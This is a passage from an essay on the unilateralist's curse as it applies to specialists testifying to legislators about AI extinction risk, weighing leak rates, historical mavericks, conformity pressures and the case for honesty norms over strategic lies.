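
On the earlier figures, lying does better than simply saying "5%" only if the chance of exposure is below 20%. If each insider carries a 5% risk of exposing the lie, there can be at most four insiders. Lying does better than the best honest testimony only if the chance of exposure is below 8%, which allows only one insider. Every insider also has to repeat the lie, since legislators and reporters will keep asking for the number.

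An insider who exposes a harmful lie may be right to do so. But suppose the lie is worth +1 and the twenty insiders judge it with the same independent errors as before. Each has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, so at least one almost certainly will. If everyone who thought so spoke out, the lie would be exposed even though it was beneficial. Some might keep quiet, though, because they expect a scandal to damage the bill more than the lie does.

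The 5% figure for each insider may be too high. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) estimated how often people reveal secrets, using three that came out: the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance, the Tuskegee syphilis experiment and the FBI's unreliable forensic tests. His estimates range from about 4 in a million to 2.5 in 10,000 per person per year. Even at the higher rate, the chance that any of twenty insiders would leak the secret within ten years is only about 5%.

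However, Grimes deliberately chose assumptions that favoured the conspirators. He assumed that all 30,000 of the agency's staff knew about the surveillance. For the FBI he counted 500 people, although only 28 agents were involved in its discredited hair analysis. If only those 28 had known, his method would give each person about a 0.4% chance of leaking per year, and a secret shared by twenty insiders would have a 57% chance of leaking within ten years. On the other hand, he used only secrets that came out, which may make people look worse at keeping them than they are. He concluded that conspiracies which stay secret probably do so because few people know, not because each person is especially unlikely to talk.

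An institute's staff might talk more readily than an intelligence agency's, because they don't risk prison and many chose the work because they care about the truth. But they might also believe more strongly in the cause, and so be less likely to talk. These rates don't show whether the right figure for a particular institute is 5% or far less, but they suggest that a secret shared by two people is much safer than one shared by twenty.

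### Whether acting alone has usually been good

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. Much of what people now call progress came from individuals whose contemporaries disapproved of their actions. In the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues admit that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and call this embarrassing for their argument.

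They offer several explanations. People may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget the greater number who failed. Past societies may also have been so deferential that the curse was a useful counterweight, in which case removing it without also reducing the deference could make things worse. The 2013 version adds that betting on science and innovation may have been a single large gamble that succeeded by luck, so its success doesn't show that it was wise.

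David Hornbein's essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes the historical record much more seriously. He thinks the old pressures to conform are still strong. People are loyal to their friends, institutions punish dissenters or deny them funding, and it is hard to think of anything better than what everyone already does. He argues that a general principle of conformity would slow progress further, and that anyone who wants to stop an action should point to the specific harm it would do. His examples of people who did great good by acting alone include Stanislav Petrov, Oskar Schindler, Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman.

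These examples give the advocate little support. Petrov said what he believed about a missile warning, and Semmelweis said what he believed about doctors washing their hands. Schindler and Tubman did deceive people, but the people they deceived wanted to kill or enslave those they were protecting. None of the four misled an audience that needed accurate information to protect itself.

Hornbein is right to ask for specific harms. Critics of the advocate's lie can name several, such as a legislator's vote for a bad bill and the damage to later witnesses. The curse explains why a group may still cause those harms even when all its members have carefully considered them, and is not itself an additional harm.

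One commenter on Hornbein's essay replied that acting alone could be good until suddenly it isn't, because technology is entering a new phase. Another answered that people in every age could have said the same. Stuart Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument for the curse in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, a reply in the review forum of the journal that published the original paper, but he thinks institutions often control its effects. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on despite signs of side effects, because later trials exist to detect them. Markets similarly depend on entrepreneurs trying ideas that most people think are worthless.

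Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where society has no such protection. He names small risks of enormous harm, badly regulated fields and new technologies, and says that future AI is all three. People have little data on small risks of enormous harm and have to rely on models, so their estimates vary more, which can make the curse considerably worse. If the standard deviation of the advocates' errors is 2 instead of 1, the chance that at least one of four tells the harmful lie rises from 50% to 77%.

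He was discussing projects and inventions, not testimony. A public hearing offers some protection against a false number, because opponents can challenge the advocate's reasoning and other witnesses can give lower estimates. But a hearing is much less likely to reveal her credence than a drug trial is to reveal a side effect.

### Honest outliers and lies the group approves

The principle of conformity could also do harm if advocates applied it to sincere statements. Suppose one specialist believes the risk is 40% and nineteen others believe it is about 5%. She thinks telling the legislator her view would help, while the others think it would make the whole field look mad. If she defers to them about what to do, she will keep quiet, or misreport her view if they would prefer her to say "5%".

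Her silence would also damage the group's own judgement, since its members can't learn from estimates they never hear. Another commenter on Hornbein's essay notes that when forecasters who don't usually agree reach the same conclusion, people should be more confident in it than any one forecaster is. That benefit is lost if social pressure has already made the forecasters alike. The commenter recommends that people talk freely and consult a range of views before important actions: "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." This rule is sensible for a government considering whether to alter the climate, but it is harder to apply to testimony, because when the specialist says "40%" she is sharing an opinion and may also be changing a vote.

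Conformity can also protect a lie that most of a group favours. Suppose that fifteen of the twenty people at the institute favour saying 20%. If the other five defer to the majority, they will help keep the secret, and the lie is less likely to be exposed than it would be among more independent people. The 2013 version of the paper has a similar example, in which powerful mafia bosses form a cartel that any one of them could destroy by withdrawing. Society is better off if they find it hard to cooperate. The bosses may even believe they are working for the common good, and follow the principle for that reason.

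Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most of the people with access to them presumably thought that he shouldn't, so he would have lost a vote among his peers. They suggest that he might have won if outsiders had voted too. (A commenter on Hornbein's essay doubts that this was a fair case of the curse, since many of those peers had taken part in what the papers revealed.)

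A wider vote would also help with the agreed lie. The legislators and the public will bear the consequences, so the fifteen supporters shouldn't count only their own opinions. They can't ask outsiders without revealing the secret, but they can imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew it. Few legislators would vote for witnesses to deceive them about the risk of extinction. However, the supporters have to imagine this vote themselves, and people who want to lie may persuade themselves that their audience would forgive them.

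### Whether honesty escapes the curse

Advocates who follow a norm of stating their credences don't have to judge whether saying "20%" would do more good than saying "5%", which is the judgement that goes wrong in the model. It therefore no longer matters how many of them might get it wrong. The norm also works without anyone keeping a secret, and it lets a specialist whose credence is 40% say so without first winning a vote.

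The unilateralist's curse returns if advocates allow themselves exceptions whenever a false number would do enough good. Each advocate would then have to estimate how much good the false number would do, and with twenty advocates, at least one would probably overestimate it. An exception for obvious emergencies is less dangerous, because people are less likely to disagree about whether they are in one.

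Even under an honesty rule with no exceptions, an advocate has to decide whether to speak. Suppose that publishing a true number now would do harm, perhaps by encouraging a government to race for a powerful technology. If twenty specialists know the number and each judges separately whether publication would help, the earlier calculation still applies, and when the true value of publishing is −1, there is a 97% chance that at least one of them publishes. In this case the curse affects the choice of whether to say anything instead of the choice of number.

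Still, the mistake is usually less serious. The legislator who hears a true number at a bad time at least learns what the speaker thinks and can use it in his next decision. If the harm comes from publicity, the specialists can also discuss the timing without admitting to each other that they plan to deceive anyone.

A direct question from a legislator removes much of the witness's remaining choice, because he has already decided that he wants to know. She can still decline to answer, but if her institute has promised to publish all its staff's estimates, she has little left to decide. The earlier proposal that people who fear AI should speak out together has a similar advantage, since the group decides once instead of leaving the decision to its most eager member.

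Journalists can also choose the highest number even when every specialist is honest. Suppose twenty specialists sincerely report credences that average 5%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the credences follow a bell curve, the highest will be about 8.7% on average, and a reader who sees only that figure will think the specialists are much more worried than they are. A specialist who puts the risk at 9% can reduce this effect by giving her own figure and adding that most of her colleagues put it closer to 5%.
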